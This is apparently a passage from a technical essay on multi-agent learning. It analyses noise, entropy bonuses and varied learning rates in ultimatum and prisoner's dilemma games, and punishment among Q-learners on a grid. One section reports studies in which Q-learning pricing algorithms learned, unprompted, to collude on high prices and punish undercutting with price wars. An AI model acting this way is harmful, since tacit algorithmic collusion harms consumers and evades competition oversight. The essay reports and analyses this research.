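A simplified game shows why the ratio matters. The proposer either splits 4 equally, which the responder always accepts, or keeps 3 and offers 1. If the responder refuses the low offer, both get nothing.

In the ring's terms, making the equal offer is cooperating and refusing the low offer is punishing. The temptation g is 1, the penalty p is 3 and the punishment cost k is 1. Write x for the share of proposers that make the equal offer and y for the share of responders that refuse the low one. With noise levels $\nu_x$ and $\nu_y$, the equations are the replicator equations from the worked example, with one extra term in each:

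$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)(p\,y-g) + \nu_x\left(\tfrac12 - x\right)$$

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = -k\,y(1-y)(1-x) + \nu_y\left(\tfrac12 - y\right)$$

The extra terms pull each population towards an even mix of its two strategies. Suppose that almost all proposers make the equal offer and that y is above the punishment threshold. Noise among proposers then keeps the share of low offers at about

$$1-x \approx \frac{\nu_x}{2(p\,y-g)}$$

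These low offers make refusing costly, so y falls. Noise among responders pushes y back towards one half. The two effects balance when

$$\frac{\nu_y}{\nu_x} = \frac{k\,y(1-y)}{(p\,y-g)(1-2y)}$$

In the two-offer game, the right side is at least 3 + 2√2, or about 5.8, for any y between the threshold of 1/3 and one half. Responders must therefore be at least about 5.8 times as noisy as proposers for equal offers to last. If they are, refusal settles at a stable level between 41% and 50%. Both noise levels can be extremely small, since reducing them by the same factor leaves the balance unchanged.

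Random responders also have to refuse often enough. Gale and colleagues point out that if a proposer got 5 instead of 3 from an accepted low offer, no amount of noise would help. Responders would then have to refuse more than 60% of low offers to deter them, and responders choosing at random refuse only half.

They use the same reasoning to explain why people in experiments end up close to the outcome without punishment in the Best Shot game but not in the ultimatum game. In the Best Shot game, one player can leave the other to pay for a public good, and the second player can punish this only by refusing to pay as well. In their simplified version of the game, the second player would have to refuse about 89% of the time to deter the first.

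### What the simplification leaves out

In the two-offer game, responders must be nearly six times as noisy as proposers, but in the full game equal noise is enough. Van Schoor (2017) argues in *Using Minigames to Explain Imperfect Outcomes in the Ultimatum Game* that studying a small game on its own is unsatisfactory, and that the small game should be tied explicitly to the full game. He finds a separate small game inside the full game for each offer that could become established. Low offers are easier to stabilise, partly because a proposer has more to lose by offering even less, and partly because random learning produces more of the refusals that matter.

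Suppose everyone offers 7. A proposer that offers 6 instead gains 1 unit if the responder accepts but loses 33 if it refuses, so a refusal rate of about 3% is enough to deter it. Among responders who would accept 7, one strategy in seven refuses 6, so random learning pushes the refusal rate towards 14%, almost five times what is needed. In the two-offer game, random learning pushes the refusal rate towards 50% when 33% is needed, so the pressure against refusing can lower the rate much less before it stops deterring low offers.

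The final offer also depends on the distribution of the noise. When Gale and colleagues made random responders more likely to accept very low offers, the final offer fell. They warn readers not to attach much importance to the exact figure of 9.

### The same noise in the ring

With g = 1 and p = 5, the balance equation implies that cooperation on the ring can last if the noise in agents' punishment policies is more than k times the noise in their cooperation policies. Equal noise is enough whenever k is below 1. With k = 0.1 and both noise levels at 0.01, the punishment policy settles at about 0.49, and agents defect about 0.3% of the time. Universal defection is also stable at these values, so the group still has to start in the region that leads to cooperation.

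This result differs from the exploration example, where random punishing left the agents' policies unchanged and did nothing to save cooperation. Here, the random changes are to the policies themselves, and each one stays until learning removes it. That happens slowly when hardly anyone defects, so the changes accumulate.

An entropy bonus, which many policy-gradient methods include, can have a similar effect. It rewards an agent for keeping its choices varied. If the bonus has weight τ, the slope of K's punishment policy becomes

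$$-k\,(1-x_L) + \tau \ln\frac{1-y_K}{y_K}$$

The second term is positive when the punishment policy is below one half. With k and τ both at 0.1, punishment would rise to about 27% even if everyone defected. That is above the 20% threshold, so agents would learn to cooperate. Once they did, punishment would settle very close to 50%.

An entropy bonus this strong would rescue the group from universal defection wherever it started, without foresight or a bonus specifically for punishing. But this works only because the threshold is low. In Tang and colleagues' Coin Game, the threshold was about 91%, which an entropy bonus can't reach because it pulls towards 50%.

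### Different learning rates

Wolfe and Plotkin keep the naive gradient and add no noise to their main simulations. Their agents play the iterated prisoner's dilemma, so they can respond to the previous round. Each agent's strategy consists of two probabilities. Reciprocity is the probability that it cooperates after its partner cooperates, and forgiveness is the probability that it cooperates after its partner defects.

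Cooperating costs c and gives the partner a benefit b. As in tit-for-tat, an agent punishes by withdrawing its cooperation, which saves it c and has no separate cost.

Removing the fee is not enough, though, since the population still defected when every learning rate was 0.2. The population that cooperated had rates spread evenly between 0.01 and 0.39, which also average 0.2. It approached generous tit-for-tat, which always returns cooperation and sometimes forgives a defection.

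To see what an agent gains by cooperating, let r be its partner's reciprocity minus its partner's forgiveness. If the agent cooperates one percentage point more often in the long run, its partner cooperates r percentage points more often. Each extra act of cooperation therefore costs the agent c and brings back a benefit of br on average. Cooperating more is worthwhile when

$$r > \frac{c}{b}$$

In the main simulations, c/b is one half. If a learner's partner cooperates 90% of the time after cooperation and 20% after defection, r is 0.7, so the learner should learn to cooperate more. If the partner instead cooperated 60% of the time after defection, r would be only 0.3, and the learner should learn to defect more because its partner forgives defection too often.

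The population with varied learning rates goes through four stages:

1. **Forgiveness collapses.** At first, partners have random strategies and r averages zero, so every agent learns to reduce both reciprocity and forgiveness. Fast learners soon defect almost all the time. Slow learners have barely moved by then, and against a population of defectors, the gradient lowers forgiveness 999 times as fast as reciprocity. Some of them therefore lose their forgiveness but keep their reciprocity.
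2. **Nobody forgives.** All the agents now have the lowest possible forgiveness and differ only in reciprocity. If enough of them are highly reciprocal, cooperating becomes worthwhile for the others.
3. **Cooperation spreads.** The most reciprocal agents start to forgive, and the rest follow. By step 5,800, every agent has the highest possible reciprocity and forgiveness averages 0.41.
4. **The population settles.** Forgiveness approaches 1 − c/b, or one half, where r is exactly c/b. An agent then earns the same against this population whatever it does, so its gradient is zero.

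The second stage largely determines the outcome. At this point, Wolfe and Plotkin switched the population with varied learning rates to a single low rate, and it still went on to cooperate. When they gave the equal-rate population varied rates, it still ended in defection. By then, the equal-rate population had higher average reciprocity but lacked the highly reciprocal agents needed to start a recovery.

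Slow learners thus preserve a strategy that becomes useful later but do not create it, so a population that started without highly reciprocal agents would have nothing to preserve.

### Recovery after a disturbance

Wolfe and Plotkin then disturbed populations of 250 agents that were already playing generous tit-for-tat. In 500 runs for each kind of population, they shifted the strategies of a random share of the agents by at most 0.01 each. Populations with varied rates always returned to full reciprocity, but no agent did so in populations with equal rates.

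This is a clear advantage over punishment in the ring, where each disturbance permanently lowers the punishment policy. But generous tit-for-tat is not stable in the strict sense. A small disturbance can set off a large decline, and slow learners bring about the recovery by continuing to reciprocate during the decline. Wolfe and Plotkin prove that if all the agents learn at the same rate, and that rate is not too high, recovery is impossible after they all become slightly more forgiving together.

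The results also depend on the payoffs and the number of agents. Cooperation becomes more common as b rises relative to c, but in some games no spread of learning rates can sustain it. Under the same conditions, populations of 10 had mixed outcomes, while those of 1,000 nearly always ended the same way.

Adding small random changes to every strategy update also led a population to something like generous tit-for-tat, even when all its agents had equal rates. The random changes did not help isolated pairs. Among 1,000 pairs of these noisy learners, 98.9% had fallen below 5% cooperation by step 1,240. Unlike an agent with only one partner, an agent in a large population can learn from the few reciprocal partners that remain.

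### Varied rates in the ring

The same variation would probably not prevent defection in the ring. Suppose K learns to cooperate at one rate and its watcher, M, adjusts its punishing at another. In the earlier calculations, k is then multiplied by the ratio of M's rate to K's. If M learns a quarter as fast as K, punishment fades a quarter as fast relative to K's learning, and the break-even cost rises from 1.8 to 7.2. If M learns four times as fast as K, the break-even cost falls to 0.45.

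Varied rates therefore help some pairs and harm others. Suppose each agent draws its learning rate from a range with the same proportions as Wolfe and Plotkin's, and both policies start at 0.5. At k = 5, about 16% of pairs reach cooperation, compared with none when the rates are equal. At k = 1, about 27% end in defection, again compared with none.

A cooperative pair in the ring also can't help the others recover. K's average update depends only on M's punishing, so K learns nothing from a slow learner elsewhere that still punishes. In Wolfe and Plotkin's model, by contrast, every agent plays every other, and a few reciprocal agents can change what everyone learns.

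### When memory makes punishing pay

Memory can make punishing worthwhile for a naive learner even when punishing carries a fee. K still treats the others' policies as fixed, but those policies can already include a response to whether K punishes. For example, if the others follow the rule from the first section and defect permanently once anyone leaves a defection unpunished, the naive gradient favours punishing unless K is extremely impatient.

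Such a response is hard to start and sustain. Suppose L cooperates 90% of the time after being punished for defecting and 50% of the time after defecting unpunished. Punishing lowers K's reward by 0.5 but raises its expected reward in the next round by 0.8, so K learns to punish. But if K always punishes defections with the same probability, L gains nothing by responding differently in the two cases. L will learn to cooperate more in both or less in both, and K's reason to punish will disappear as the difference shrinks. The arrangement can last only if each agent's behaviour gives the other a reason to keep responding.

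Memory makes a cooperative equilibrium possible for naive learners, but those trained by Foerster and colleagues mostly failed to find one.

### Price wars between learning algorithms

Some learners find a punishing strategy by trial and error. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated competing firms that used Q-learning algorithms to set prices. Keeping prices high is a form of cooperation for these firms, because each could gain customers by undercutting the others.

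The algorithms learned to charge prices a little below the monopoly level and well above the competitive level. If one firm cut its price, a temporary price war followed, and then prices gradually returned to their earlier level. The algorithms didn't communicate, and nobody had programmed them to collude. Collusion weakened as the number of firms increased but was still substantial with three or four. It also survived differences between the firms and random changes in the market.

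After taking action a in situation s, receiving a reward and arriving in situation s′, a Q-learner updates Q(s, a), its estimate of that action's long-run value:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\text{reward} + \beta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here, α is the learning rate and β is the discount factor. The last term credits an action with the value of the situation it leads to. Because past prices are part of the situation, an algorithm can learn that a price cut lowers its profit for a while but leads to higher prices later. It can learn this without predicting how its rival will learn.

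This experiment drops the assumption that policies ignore earlier rounds, and it has no separate fee for punishing. A price war lowers profits, but a firm that has just been undercut may lose even more customers if it keeps its price high, so part of its retaliatory price cut can be profitable immediately.

High prices alone would be weak evidence of learned punishment. Calvano and colleagues point to a 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak in which Q-learning firms chose how much to produce. Firms with no memory and no concern for the future still restricted output and raised prices, and they did so more than firms that had both. A firm without memory can't respond to a rival's deviation, so the high prices probably meant that the algorithms had failed to learn what was best for them. The 2020 experiment therefore examined the algorithms' strategies as well as their prices.

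The same distinction lies behind a dispute over a 2021 study by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reply in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the two sets of algorithms differ because theirs explore by trying actions at random, whereas those in the 2021 study explore mechanically. They maintain that algorithms of the same general type learn genuine collusion when exploration is random.

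The algorithms also learned slowly, typically needing hundreds of thousands of repetitions before their behaviour settled, although prices began to rise much earlier. There is no general guarantee that Q-learners will settle when they play one another, because each one's situation keeps changing as its rivals learn.

The experiment is good evidence that agents can learn to punish without predicting how others will learn, but weaker evidence that policy-gradient learners can. A Q-learner can switch to a very different action as soon as that action has the highest estimated value, while a policy-gradient learner has to change its policy in small steps, and defection may be more rewarding at every step.

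### When cooperators have to punish

In *Emergence of cooperation under punishment* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), agents learn whether to cooperate but not whether to punish. The researchers placed 10,000 Q-learners on a grid, where each played the prisoner's dilemma with its four nearest neighbours. Cooperators punished each defecting neighbour with a fixed probability of 20%. The temptation to defect was 0.1 per neighbour, and each agent could see the number of cooperators among itself and its neighbours.

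This drops the assumption that an agent can cooperate without punishing. The only way to avoid the cost of punishing is to defect.

Without any punishment, about 47% of the agents cooperated. With a low punishment cost, cooperation rose steadily as the penalty increased. With a high cost of 0.4, the outcome changed abruptly. Cooperation fell almost to zero in runs with penalties of 0.60, 0.61 and 0.62, but reached a high level at 0.63, 0.64 and 0.65. A penalty that was slightly too weak therefore left the group much worse off than no punishment.

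The ring's punishment threshold would not predict this collapse. With a penalty of 0.6, a defector loses an average of 0.12 for each cooperating neighbour, which is already more than the temptation of 0.1. The trouble is that cooperators also pay for punishing. Looking only at the current round, an agent with n cooperating neighbours gains the following amount by cooperating instead of defecting:

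$$n(0.2p-0.1) - (4-n)(0.1+0.2k)$$

At p = 0.6 and k = 0.4, the advantage of cooperating over defecting is 0.08 if all four neighbours cooperate and −0.12 if one of them defects. A single defector therefore makes cooperation the worse choice for its neighbours, so defection can spread.

Unlike in Tang and colleagues' proof, the cost of punishing doesn't cancel out here, because only cooperators pay it.

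Clusters can protect cooperators because those inside have few defectors to punish. With a penalty of 1 and a cost of 0.525, cooperation first declined and the remaining cooperators formed small groups. In some runs the groups then grew and merged until cooperators dominated the grid, while in others with the same settings the cooperators died out. When Zhao and colleagues gradually raised the cost and then lowered it again, the amount of cooperation at a given cost depended on whether the cost was rising or falling.

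In a run where cooperation spread, agents learned to cooperate when they saw at least two cooperators, counting themselves, and to defect otherwise. By the formula above, an agent in that run needs at least three cooperating neighbours before cooperating increases its immediate reward. Agents probably cooperate with fewer because they put a weight of 0.9 on future rewards, and cooperating now can make their neighbours cooperate later.

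These agents would probably stop punishing if they could learn whether to punish separately from whether to cooperate. Their policies depend on how many neighbours cooperated, not on who punished. If the others' policies stayed fixed, neighbours would treat an agent the same way if it cooperated without punishing, and it would no longer lose payoff by punishing.
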